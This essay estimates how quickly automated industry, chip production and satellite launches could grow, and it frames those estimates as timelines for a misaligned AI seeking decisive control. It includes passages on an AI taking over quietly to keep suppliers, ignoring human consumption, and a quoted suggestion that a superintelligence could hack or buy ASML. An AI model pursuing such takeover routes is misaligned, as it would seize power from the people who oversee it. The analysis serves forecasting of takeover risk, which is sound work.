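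The *Robert E. Peary* was one of about 2,700 Liberty ships, simple cargo vessels that American yards built to a common design. Its yard was trying to set a speed record, and workers had prepared large sections of the ship, some weighing more than 100 tons, before the timed build began. The ordinary Liberty ships are better evidence, because their build time fell from about eight months to six weeks through welding, prefabrication and practice, without any new physics. To achieve this, the country had to build new shipyards and train hundreds of thousands of people.

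Aircraft production took longer to speed up. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in the spring of 1941 but didn't reach its target of one bomber an hour until 1944. The delay came from making thousands of special tools, finding workers and housing for them, and coping with constant design changes, rather than from constructing the building. American factories as a whole increased their output of military aircraft sixteenfold, from about 6,000 in 1940 to about 96,000 in 1944. British and French orders had already paid for some of the expansion, and the country had a huge car industry to convert and millions of people looking for work.

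These cases make it hard to argue that an AI would need the usual two years to build a factory or a data centre. But they all depended on an intact economy. An AI that took over quietly would inherit the suppliers and trained workers needed to build this fast, while one that wrecked the economy to gain power would lose many of them. Even an intact economy can support only so many rushed projects at once, because a hundred such factories would compete for the same cranes, electricians and transformers.

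### Whether AI would speed up chip production

Chips are the hardest case for anyone who expects AI to speed up manufacturing quickly. A sceptical estimate from inside the chip industry is that if an AI could do all the world's office work at ten times human speed, the growth rate of chip output would rise by only 20 to 30% over the next two or three years. Leading-edge capacity would then grow by about 17 or 18% a year instead of 14%, so after three years it would be only 8 to 11% higher than without the AI.

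The argument that physical delays slow chipmaking is mostly sound. New machines take a year or more to arrive. A new production process also starts with a low yield (the share of chips that work), and engineers raise it by running wafers, finding the defects and changing the settings. A change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350. If each trial takes three months and has to wait for the one before, three years allow only twelve rounds, however fast the analysis. Engineers can answer many questions in days instead of months by running wafers through only the steps they want to study, but some defects appear only when the full process is running at full volume.

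The lithography figures used to support this estimate are less reliable. They put ASML's output at about 65 EUV machines a quarter, but ASML's *Financial performance*, part of its 2025 annual report, lists only 48 for the whole of 2025, after 44 in 2024. The larger number probably includes every kind of lithography machine, because ASML sold 66 new ones in the third quarter of 2025. EUV output in 2025 was therefore less than a fifth of what the mistaken figure implies, which makes the sceptics' case look stronger.

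ASML's growth plans make this limit look weaker. In July 2026, ASML (2026) reported capacity for about 65 low-NA machines that year, planned to add 30% for 2027, and was studying another 30% for 2028. With both increases, output would rise from 44 machines in 2025 to about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028, two and a half times the 2025 figure. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* that by October the company was looking for ways to go beyond the second 30%.

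Counting machines also misses improvements to each machine. The model that made up most of ASML's low-NA sales in 2025 prints 220 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for its predecessor, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. ASML can also raise the output of machines that customers already own. It earned €3.29 billion from servicing and upgrades in the third quarter of 2026, up from €1.96 billion a year earlier. Upgrades don't require a new building or a place in the queue for new machines.

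However, a rise in deliveries of lithography machines raises total chip output by a smaller percentage, because most machines in use were delivered in earlier years. If factories started with 300 EUV machines (an invented number), adding 65 in a year would bring them to 365. If ASML delivered 30% more, or about 85, they would have 385, which is about 5% more. The sceptical estimate may therefore be about right for the total number of leading-edge wafers over two or three years, even though it understates how quickly ASML can grow.

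For AI chips, it is probably much too low. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 12% of the world's advanced logic dies in 2025, but more than 90% of its advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Most of the other dies went into products such as phones and laptops. If all the dies had gone into AI chips, there would have been enough for about eight times as many AI chips without any new EUV machines. Using them would have required far more packaging and memory, but packaging capacity can grow quickly. At TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, it rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later.

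### Larger orders and older chips

Larger orders could ease the chip bottleneck, because suppliers hold back partly for fear that demand will vanish. ASML has to hire people and order parts long before it gets paid, and Nordqvist points out that customers can still change their forecasts before delivery. A buyer who guaranteed to take all of a supplier's output for five years would remove most of that risk. Something like this has begun to happen. ASML's chief executive said on an earnings call, transcribed in *ASML Holding NV*, that some customers wanted to place orders for 2029 and even 2030.

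Larger orders raise output slowly, though. ASML is expanding but still expects demand for its machines to exceed supply in both 2027 and 2028, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026). By late 2026, a buyer could pay for a place in the queue for those two years, but more spending could add only a limited number of machines to the supply.

Factories can make fairly advanced chips without EUV by using immersion lithography machines, an earlier type that prints through a thin layer of water, and printing each layer in several passes. ASML had capacity to build about 130 immersion machines in 2026, twice its capacity for low-NA EUV machines, and planned to add 30% for 2027. It may also have spare capacity across its older types as a whole. It sold 374 non-EUV machines in 2024 and only 279 in 2025, so its factories could probably have made more than customers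 wanted.

Older chips are good enough to control a drone's motors or guide a simple missile, but running a misaligned AI itself is much more demanding. If an older chip does a fifth of the work of a modern one for the same electricity, the AI would need five times as many chips and five times as much power to match a modern data centre. It would avoid the wait for EUV machines, but would have to wait for transformers and turbines to supply the extra power.

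### Lead times at larger scale

Bigger projects take longer, and Epoch AI has tried to put a number on it. Its best guess is that every tenfold increase in an AI company's stock of computing power adds about a year to the lead time:

$$L(C) \approx L_0 + (1\ \text{year}) \times \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)$$

where *L*₀ is the lead time at the present scale *C*₀. The estimate comes from the constraints that appear one after another as spending rises. A company spending less than $30 million on computing can rent the chips almost at once. One spending $300 billion, ten thousand times as much, needs new chip factories and waits four to five years. On this basis Epoch AI expected longer lead times to push a trillion-dollar computing cluster back from about 2030 to about 2035. The slope is uncertain, and the same analysis allows for an increase of "4 months instead of 8 months" per tenfold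 step, which doesn't match its own headline figure of a year.

Much of the five-year delay also comes from investors' caution. Epoch AI assumes that they build at one scale and wait to see whether it pays before committing to the next. If a $30 billion project takes two and a half years and a $300 billion one takes four and a half, building one after the other takes seven years, while starting both at once takes four and a half. A government at war might start both at once, or an AI that controlled the money and did not care about profit.

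The supply of AI chips is still growing very fast, though growth has slowed since 2023. The computing capacity that manufacturers add each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6-fold.

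Computing capacity can grow this much faster than the number of wafers because each generation of chips does more work and AI takes a larger share of the wafers. AI's share cannot keep rising indefinitely. If AI chips needed 2.5 times as many logic dies each year as the year before, they would use up the whole 2025 supply in a little over two years, and further growth would depend on new factories with lead times of four or five years. Epoch AI thinks robots and AI-designed projects might shorten those lead times but calls this very speculative, since the robots would first have to exist in large numbers.

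## How fast automated industry could multiply

Robots could multiply quickly if robots did the work of making them. At present, a shortage of workers limits how far production can grow. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that extra factories are of little use without people to staff them. Today's economy therefore consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and spends most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. If machines could do every job in a factory, including a robot factory, their owners could put nearly all of the output into more machines, which would then build even more.

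The machines in an automated industry would together make everything they needed, including one another. Some would dig ore, while others smelted metal, wound motors or put up buildings, so no single robot would have to copy itself. A misaligned AI that had to outproduce its opponents would need this industry to double several times, so the doubling time largely determines how long that route to decisive control would take.

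### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), expect physical growth to start later and be slower than growth in AI's abilities. A company that has trained an AI can run millions of copies at once, but even with a perfect robot design it would need years to make millions of robots.

In the meantime, AI could raise output by directing people. In this stage, called AI-directed human labour, workers carry phones or other sensors so that an AI can see and hear what they are doing and tell them what to do next. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could make workers about twice as productive, and that better planning could make firms about three times as productive. The number of manual workers could also double if office workers who had lost their jobs to AI took manual jobs. Multiplying these gains gives a factor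 of 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to about ten. That may be too high, because the gains overlap: top firms are productive partly because they employ better workers. Output also couldn't rise tenfold without far more steel and electricity.

Robot factories come next, once AI-directed robots can do the manual work. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar think that with today's physical technology and plentiful AI, the stock could at first double in about a year. They reach this estimate in two ways.

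One way to estimate how fast automated industry could double is to compare the value of American manufacturers' buildings and equipment with the value they add each year. The buildings and equipment are worth about twice as much, so manufacturing could reproduce them in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less.

The other calculation starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. It works day and night and is twice as productive as an average worker, so it does $240,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in five months. But the robot's price covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, since the manufacturer spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, each factory would have to pay for itself in about a year. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate from five months to between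 one and two years. They then lower it to about a year, because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

Later machines would probably be smaller, since small things are usually quicker to build. If nanotechnology is feasible, it would be the last stage, and Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could then fall to days or weeks.

### The Von Neumann growth rate

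Both calculations treat all capital as interchangeable, although a car plant can't turn its cars into a steelworks. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts, accounts for this by using input-output tables, in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, shows how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points.

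Binder took the tables for 2017, which divide the economy into 398 sectors, and added data on the buildings and equipment that each sector owns and how fast they wear out. Let *x* be the list of every sector's yearly output. All of this output has to go somewhere:

$$x = Ax + Dx + B\,\frac{dx}{dt} + c$$

*Ax* is what industries use up in making other goods, *Dx* replaces worn-out capital, *B* d*x*/d*t* is the new capital that growth requires, and *c* is what people consume. Now suppose that people consume nothing and every sector grows at the same rate *λ*. The equation becomes

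$$(I - A - D)\,x = \lambda B x$$

where *I* is the identity matrix, so *Ix* is just *x*. The left side is what remains after production and repairs, and the right side is the new capital needed to grow at rate *λ*. The highest *λ* that every sector can sustain is the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to find it. No economy can keep growing faster than this without changing its production methods.

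Suppose, using invented numbers, that an economy makes only one product. Each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of inputs and 5 cents of repairs, and requires 60 cents' worth of capital. That leaves 45 cents to invest, so the growth rate is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75 a year.

Because this growth compounds continuously, the doubling time is

$$D = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

Binder's main figure before corrections is a continuous growth rate of 0.788 a year, which means output doubles about every 10.6 months. After 12 months, output would be 2.2 times as large, which is more than 78.8% growth because the new machines start adding to output before the year is over.

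The 0.788 figure assumes that factories run day and night, stopping only for things like maintenance, and it includes the cost of replacing workers. A robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock does about $260,000 worth of work a year at $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in six weeks. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces more than a hundred workers. The number of workers it replaces depends on how much computing power matches a human brain, and plausible estimates of that span four orders of magnitude.

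If labour were free, the growth rate would be 0.85 a year instead of 0.79, so buying robots and computing hardly slows growth at these prices. In Binder's tables, a tenfold rise in their cost reduces the rate to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. This seems to conflict with his later statement that even a rise of that size would make no significant difference.

### Depletion, construction and consumption

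Binder then corrects for several things that would slow growth. In the table, each row includes the corrections in the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, factories running day and night | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining, oil and gas need twice as much capital | 0.70 | 12 months |
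| Construction and delivery take time | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Metals barely affect the result. Poorer ores require perhaps two or three times as much equipment for each tonne of copper, but mining is a small part of the economy. Fuel matters more. Binder calculates that building an economy four times larger with present methods would use up most of the world's oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it would be disastrous for the climate. A fully electric economy would grow at about 0.45 a year on solar power with batteries or 0.50 on nuclear power, before any correction for construction or consumption. The 0.70 in the table therefore looks too high for an economy that must give up fossil fuels.

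Construction delays have a surprisingly small effect at these rates. The table assumes that buildings take six months to come into use and equipment takes one month. If buildings took two years and equipment took no time, and mining costs stayed the same, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49, which means a doubling time of 17 months.

Consumption has the largest effect, but it may be the least relevant to a takeover. Binder assumes that people consume part of their new wealth, as standard models of saving predict. A misaligned AI in charge of an industry would have less reason to allow this, and if it ignored human wants entirely, the industry would grow at a rate closer to 0.59 than to 0.32.

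Other changes would speed up growth. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder redesigns production for robots, using only methods that industry uses now or has used before. Robots need no offices, canteens or payroll departments. In an economy that doubles every year, a cheap machine that soon breaks is a better investment than one built to last 30 years, because the economy would be a billion times larger by the time the durable machine wore out. Some old methods would also become attractive again, such as those of steel mills in 1947, which used more workers and less machinery and so would suit an economy where labour is nearly free.

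Together these changes give a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. Binder is most confident about the savings from removing offices and services for human workers. The rest of the estimate depends on how flimsy machines can be and how well 1940s production data describe a modern product. He did not redo the corrections for depletion.

### Starting from the present economy

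An economy growing at the Von Neumann rate would have a very different mix of output from today's. Machinery would make up about 17% of output, compared with 1% now, and construction about 20%, compared with 5%. Today's economy produces a lot of haircuts, films and furniture and comparatively few machine tools, so it would have to shift toward machinery and construction before it could double every year.

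Binder modelled this change with a simplified table of 71 sectors. In the model, electricity generation would double about four years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost, and would double again two years later. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

Machinery and metals could double within months, because the economy makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity would grow more slowly, because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of capital relative to their output. Even if every available resource went into growth and construction caused no delays, energy output would take more than two years to double.

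Energy also limits the growth rate later on. A sector's payback time is how long it takes to produce enough to replace its own capital, including everything its suppliers need from it. The economy can't grow faster than one divided by the longest payback time. With present fuels, oil and gas extraction has the longest, about 40 days. In an economy that runs on present-day solar panels, electricity generation has the longest, about 19 months, which caps growth at 0.64 a year even if no other sector limits it. Removing the energy limit would still leave a cap on growth, because machine tools and steel would then have the longest payback times.

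A small start delays growth less than one might expect. In Binder's simplest model, if investors put 13% of GDP into a separate, fully automated industry that reinvests everything it makes, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, it takes about twelve, because the industry needs only about seven extra doublings to make up for a starting investment 130 times smaller. An AI that controlled a modest robot company would face a similar delay, and each doubling of its starting stock would shorten that delay by about a year.

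These timetables start from an economy still arranged for people, so any robot industry that companies build beforehand would shorten them.

### A thousandfold expansion

A thousandfold expansion takes ten doublings, or ten years at one doubling a year. But manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them, and robots can multiply twice as fast if each one takes half as much work to build.

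Davidson and Hadshar could find no trustworthy figures for robots. In the chemical industry, production had to double between one and ten times before costs halved, depending on the product. For the whole economy the figure is about three, and for computer chips it is only 0.2. They expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. With a value of three, the expansion goes like this:

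| Doublings | Time for each | Total time so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 12 months | 3 years |
| 4 to 6 | 6 months | 4.5 years |
| 7 to 9 | 3 months | 5.25 years |
| 10 | 1.5 months | 5.4 years |

The thousandfold expansion now takes about 5.4 years instead of ten, and more than half of that goes on the first three doublings. After that the model soon breaks down. Each group of three doublings takes half as long as the one before, so the total time for infinitely many is

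$$3 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots\right) = 6 \text{ years}$$

The number of robots would become infinite after six years if the growth rate rose in steps. If the rate rose smoothly instead, the number would grow a thousandfold in 3.9 years and become infinite after 4.3. The exact date depends on details that nobody could know in advance.

In reality, something would stop the acceleration well before that. Learning makes factories more productive, but it can't make concrete harden in no time. Binder shows the effect with a simple equation. Let each unit of capital produce *q* units of new capital a year, and let each new unit take a time *ℓ* to come into use. The growth rate then satisfies

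$$\lambda = q\,e^{-\lambda \ell}$$

With no delay, the growth rate is simply *q*, so a tenfold improvement in productivity makes growth ten times faster. With a delay of six months, it helps much less:

| New capital per unit of capital a year | Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 4 months | 7 months |
| 20 units | 13 days | 2.4 months |
| 200 units | 1.3 days | 5 weeks |

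Raising productivity a hundredfold shortens the doubling time only sixfold in the last column. Construction delays therefore have little effect on an economy that doubles every year, but they would greatly slow one that could otherwise double every month. An AI could shorten these delays. Binder's fastest scenario allows no time for permits and assumes construction matches the quickest builds on record, but it still includes the time needed for furnace linings to cure and for chip factories to raise their yields.

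Energy also limits how large the economy could grow. Solar panels covering all of the world's land would deliver about 6,000 terawatts, roughly 330 times present power use. If energy use grew in step with output, the economy would reach that limit after eight or nine doublings. The number of robots could still grow a thousandfold, because there are few now, but land-based solar power could not support a thousandfold rise in the world's energy use. Growing past the limit would take something like nuclear fusion or solar power stations in space.

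### Comparisons with living things

Living things double in number much faster than any factory. Some bacteria double in hours, but Davidson and Hadshar think bacteria may be too simple to be a good guide to machines that must eventually build a modern economy. They look instead at animals with brains, which can adapt their behaviour to what they sense. In good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. On this basis, they treat days or weeks as the shortest time in which a robot population could ever double.

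Comparing automated industry to breeding rats leaves out much of what an industry has to do. A laboratory rat eats grain that a farm has already grown, but doubling an automated economy includes doubling its mines, smelters and power stations. Rats also produce only more rats. They show that physics allows a complicated object to copy itself in weeks when its materials arrive ready to use, but they don't show how soon engineers could build a machine that does the same with rock and sunlight.

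Plants are a closer comparison, because they collect their own energy. In the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, one reader raised the time a solar panel takes to generate as much energy as was used to make it. Another replied that no law of physics requires this to take a year, since floating plants such as duckweed can double within days. But duckweed doesn't have to produce high-voltage electricity, store it overnight or send it 1,000 kilometres to a steelworks.

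Detailed calculations suggest that a solar power system could double in about 16 days, including its power lines, overnight storage and the factories that make its parts. The panels would be thin plastic films designed to last one year instead of 25. This estimate depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at the scale needed, and it covers only the energy supply, not robots or chips.

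Smaller machines may multiply faster, as smaller animals do. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* had analysed a machine shop that could copy itself, and found that most industrial processes run about five times faster when everything is five times smaller, though ovens and electric motors don't. Shrinking the shop brought its doubling time down to about five weeks. The small machines could multiply first and then build full-sized ones.

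### Missing jobs, hidden bottlenecks and politics

All of these growth rates assume that machines can do every necessary job. A reader who shared Fin Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder wrote that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. Binder partly agrees. He thinks most economists, who expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth, are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and he accepts that they may be right about that.

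If automation were nearly complete, people could do the remaining work for a while. In Binder's example, humans still have to do one task in 20. The workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, so production could grow about 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran short of people. However, a former accountant may not be able to do the remaining task, especially if it is something like aligning the mirrors of a lithography machine. A misaligned AI would also depend on those people being willing to keep working.

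Averages across the economy can miss a shortage of one essential part. In a table of 398 sectors, chipmaking equipment is a small part of the economy, and its cost is a poor guide to how long it takes to make. A shortage of EUV machines could delay the production of chips for robots by years while barely affecting the model's growth rate. The calculation also assumes that the United States makes everything it needs, although the country imports EUV machines and most of its advanced chips.

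Binder (commenting as djbinder) told a reader who was concerned about chips that semiconductors are too small a share of the necessary capital to be the bottleneck, and that a growing economy can compensate for long lead times by expanding chip production. He added that he had not studied the question in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector. His argument is strong for an economy that has already reached the mix of industries that grows fastest, because it would have built enough chip factories in advance. The argument is much weaker for the first few years, before new leading-edge factories could open. Robots may be able to run on older chips, which would ease the problem.

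Materials present a similar difficulty. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* includes the objection that producing 30 times today's GDP would take more of the resources now in use than the world has. This is clearly right for oil, and Binder's own estimate is more pessimistic, since cheap oil would run out after a few doublings. But 30-fold growth is almost five doublings, which leaves years to replace oil with electricity. The objection is better evidence that growth would slow than that it would stop.

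Demand need not limit this growth, although another common objection is that nobody would buy so many goods. Demand would be a limit if companies were making cars for people who already had them, but an army can always find a use for more drones. Binder also calculates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A misaligned AI that wanted factories for its own purposes would need no customers, except perhaps at the start, when it might have to earn money to buy materials.

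Governments could ban the robots. Binder expects regulation to slow growth but not stop it, because any country that allowed an automated economy would soon be far richer than those that refused. Competition would also push countries to consume less and reinvest more. Suppose two countries of equal size could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything. If one did so and the other reinvested only half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years. These pressures are a good reason to doubt that every country would refuse for decades. But a takeover might depend on a much shorter period, and even a two-year local ban could deny an AI several doublings.

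### Outgrowing the rest of the world

One way to gain decisive control would be to grow so much faster than everyone else that they no longer mattered. Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If two countries grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes never change. But if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the larger country pulls away. Davidson models this with

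$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0 t}$$

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* is a constant. Suppose that one country starts with 60% of world output and the other with 40%, and that *k* would make the larger economy infinite after ten years. After nine years the larger country produces six times as much as the smaller, and a few weeks before the ten years are up, it produces about 50 times as much. Like the thousandfold example, the model ends in an impossible infinity, so the ratio matters only while growth can really keep accelerating.

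Trade weakens the argument because it could let the countries left behind combine their economies. A country would therefore need more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing a united opposition, and the United States has about a quarter. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar advance would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

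No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Davidson suggests that output might fall to a third at first, but a country whose economy doubled every year would recover quickly. He considers copying a more serious problem. Other countries can buy a new robot and take it apart to learn how it works, and American companies would have strong reasons to build their robots in Germany, which already has factories and workers. He concludes that a leading country or alliance could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading.

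A co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* disagreed in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. The commenter argued that if a country with superintelligent AI were advancing at 100 times normal speed, German engineers would need months or years to copy its products, which would be obsolete by then. The commenter thought even a small country such as Israel might outgrow the world with a six-month lead in AI, as long as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

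Davidson replied that the Germans would have AI too, perhaps only slightly worse, and that copying a finished product should be easier than inventing it. He also doubted that the leader could do without companies such as ASML and TSMC, because ASML could turn down a bad deal, wait six months and work with the next country that developed superintelligence. The commenter answered that a superintelligent AI could hack ASML, buy it, persuade its staff to leave or pay its suppliers to sell to someone else. Davidson agreed that a six-month lead could be enough if it gave the leader more than half of the world's useful physical capital, but doubted that capital would double every three months so soon.

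A lone AI would start much further behind than a country. Davidson considers an AI company that somehow acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If rivals catch up in AI after nine months, the company's capital has to double every month to overtake the rest of the world by then, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. At one doubling a year, it would take almost nine years to reach $400 trillion, and the rest of the world would be growing too. The same arithmetic applies if a misaligned AI secretly controls the company. Davidson thought this outcome plausible but unlikely, and later judged it more plausible if AI first improved its own software to a level far beyond AGI.

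Military superiority might take much less growth. The podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* from Forethought suggests that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology, which would be enough for military dominance. National economies have recently doubled about every 30 years, so each doubling has come with roughly 30 years of inventions. But if automated factories doubled a country's output in a year merely by copying existing designs, the country would have twice as many of the same drones and no new technology.

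The *AI 2027* co-author multiplied a six-month lead by a hundredfold speed-up to get an even larger figure, the equivalent of 50 years of military progress. The commenter argued that a lead of 20 years would have been decisive at most times in the last century. But the 50-year figure requires testing and production to speed up a hundredfold along with research. At Binder's rate of 0.788 a year, the leader's industry would grow by only about half in six months. The leader might have designs 50 years ahead of its rivals' but too few factories to build them in large numbers.

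A large lead in production does not guarantee victory. Binder calculates that if two rival countries both doubled their production every year, a two-year head start would give one four times the other's output, enough to make more of every kind of weapon. The United States had a far greater advantage over North Vietnam and still failed to win the war. But American leaders held back much of their force for political reasons, which a misaligned AI might not do.

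## How long it takes to launch and move satellites

A misaligned AI directing machines around the world would need satellites to communicate with them and to watch its opponents, who would need satellites too. Before a satellite can be useful, companies have to build it and its rocket, prepare a launch pad and wait for a suitable time to launch. The satellite then has to climb, wait for the right alignment and catch up with its intended position. More factories, pads and workers can shorten most of the delay on the ground. After launch, gravity limits how quickly the satellite can reach its position, and getting there faster takes fuel that it usually has to carry.

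### Launches in 2025 and 2026

Astronomer Jonathan McDowell's *Satellite statistics*, on Jonathan's Space Pages, lists 330 orbital launch attempts in 2025, 321 of which reached orbit. That was about 25% more attempts than in 2024, according to Aviation Week's *SpaceOps* (2026), and SpaceX and China made most of them. SpaceX alone made 170, including 165 with its Falcon 9 rocket, according to Payload's *2025 Orbital Launch Attempts by Country*.

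The consultancy BryceTech breaks down orbital launches by country in two reports titled *Global Orbital Space Launches*, one covering 2025 and the other covering the second quarter of 2026. It counts Rocket Lab, which launches mainly from New Zealand, as American.

| Home country of the launch company | 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 193 | 47 |
| China | 93 | 26 |
| Russia | 17 | 4 |
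| All countries | About 330 | 81 |

The world kept up roughly the same pace in 2026, with about 204 orbital launch attempts by 22 August, or about 320 a year (Keenable, *Orbital launch attempts reached 7,388*, 2026). SpaceX slowed down in the autumn, however. It had averaged three orbital missions a week up to its 100th of the year on 21 August (Spaceflight Now, *Live coverage*, 2026). The Falcon 9 made its 126th flight of the year on 4 December (Wall, *SpaceX launches 4 Earth-observing radar satellites, and 1 mystery spacecraft*, 2026), so it flew fewer than twice a week in the 15 weeks between those dates.

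According to Wall's *A vision of the future* (2026), November was the first month in four years in which no Falcon 9 carried satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's internet network. SpaceX plans to launch Starlinks on its much larger Starship instead, so it probably chose to slow down and had not reached a limit on how often the Falcon 9 can fly. Annual launch counts can therefore understate what a launch company could do in an emergency, but they can also overstate it, because one fault can ground a whole fleet. SpaceX launched no Falcon 9s for about two weeks after an upper-stage failure in July 2024.

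### Building satellites and rockets

A large custom-made communications satellite typically takes two to three years to build. Mass production is far quicker. BryceTech counts 1,150 spacecraft launched in the second quarter of 2026. SpaceX launched 69% of them, or about 60 a week. Most of these were Starlinks, so SpaceX must have been making them at a similar rate, unless it was drawing on a stock. Even at 60 a week, it would take three and a half years to build the roughly 11,000 Starlinks now in orbit.

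SpaceX reuses the Falcon 9's booster, the large lower stage, so it doesn't have to wait for a whole new rocket for each launch. One booster flew for the 37th time in August 2026, and the company has reflown a booster within ten days. But each launch needs a new upper stage, because that part isn't recovered. To launch 165 times in 2025, SpaceX had to finish one about every two days.

This cadence took years to build. The Falcon 9 flew 31 times in 2021, and its launch rate then doubled about every 20 months to reach 165 a year. Few competitors are close to repeating this growth. In August 2026, LandSpace became the first commercial Chinese company to land an orbital-class booster. The same month, Blue Origin identified the engine fault behind an explosion of its New Glenn rocket, and Rocket Lab was running out of time to fly its new Neutron rocket before the end of the year, according to Spaceflight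 Now's *Window for 2026 launch debut of Rocket Lab’s Neutron rocket ‘is narrowing’* (2026).

### Starship

Starship could raise the world's launch capacity more than any other rocket. It first reached orbit on its 14th flight, on 28 September 2026, and released its first operational Starlink satellites there, according to *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight* (Boyle, 2026). On the next flight, 46 days later, mechanical arms on the launch tower caught the returning upper stage for the first time, 22 and a half hours after launch. SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster too, but it came down in the Gulf of Mexico.

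That flight carried 26 of the newest Starlink satellites. Together they were due to add as much data capacity as ten Falcon 9 launches of the previous model, according to *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test* (Dinner, 2026). The number of launches will therefore become a poorer measure of launch capacity as Starship replaces Falcon 9.

Elon Musk's target is 10,000 Starship launches a year by 2030, as Wall reports in *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (2026). Reaching that from one flight every 46 days, or about eight a year, would take roughly ten doublings. To get there by the end of 2030, SpaceX would have to double Starship's launch rate every five months, four times as fast as it doubled the Falcon 9's. It has flown two Starship boosters a second time, but hasn't yet shown that it can turn either stage around quickly. Engineers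 still have to inspect the upper stage's heat shield and engines before they know whether it can fly again soon, as Greenwood reports in *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions* (2026).

### Rapid-launch trials

The US Space Force has tested how quickly it could launch a satellite in a crisis. In June 2021 it launched one on three weeks' notice, using a Pegasus rocket dropped from an aircraft. In a September 2023 trial called Victus Nox, Firefly Aerospace launched a satellite 27 hours after receiving the order.

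Most of the work fell outside the 27 hours. The Space Force had awarded the contracts about a year earlier, and both the satellite and the rocket were waiting. When the alert came, the team spent 58 hours moving the satellite to the launch base, fuelling it and attaching it to the fitting that holds it on the rocket. The Space Force then gave the launch order, which started the 27-hour clock. After launch, the satellite needed another 37 hours of checks before it could start work. These three stages add up to about five days, not counting the wait between them.

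Victus Nox showed how quickly one launch can happen when everything is ready, but Firefly's rocket did not fly again for 14 weeks, and the flight after that came more than six months later. The pace of repeated launches depends on how fast companies can replace the rockets and satellites they have used. Suppose, for illustration, that a country stores three rockets and three satellites and can build one more of each every month. It could launch three times in the first week of a crisis, but its tenth launch would come seven months in. A larger stock would delay the shortage but would require keeping more rockets and crews on standby.

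Later efforts have tested the same idea on larger satellites. In December 2024 the Space Force took a finished GPS satellite out of storage and launched it on a Falcon 9 in under five months, instead of the usual two years or so. It launched another in May 2025 in less than three months. Nearly all the time saved came from planning and paperwork, because neither the satellite nor the rocket had changed. Victus Haze, a planned exercise in which satellites from two companies inspect each other in orbit, was due in 2025 but slipped to 2026.

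### Why satellites move slowly

A satellite in low orbit travels ten times as fast as a bullet, but it may take days to reach another satellite. Reesman and Wilson explained why in a 2020 analysis for the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit organisation that advises the US government. Satellites follow predictable paths through a vast space. The region between low orbit and geostationary height, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator, has 190 times the volume of the Earth. Two satellites can meet only if they reach the same place at the same moment. Together, these facts make deliberate manoeuvres slow.

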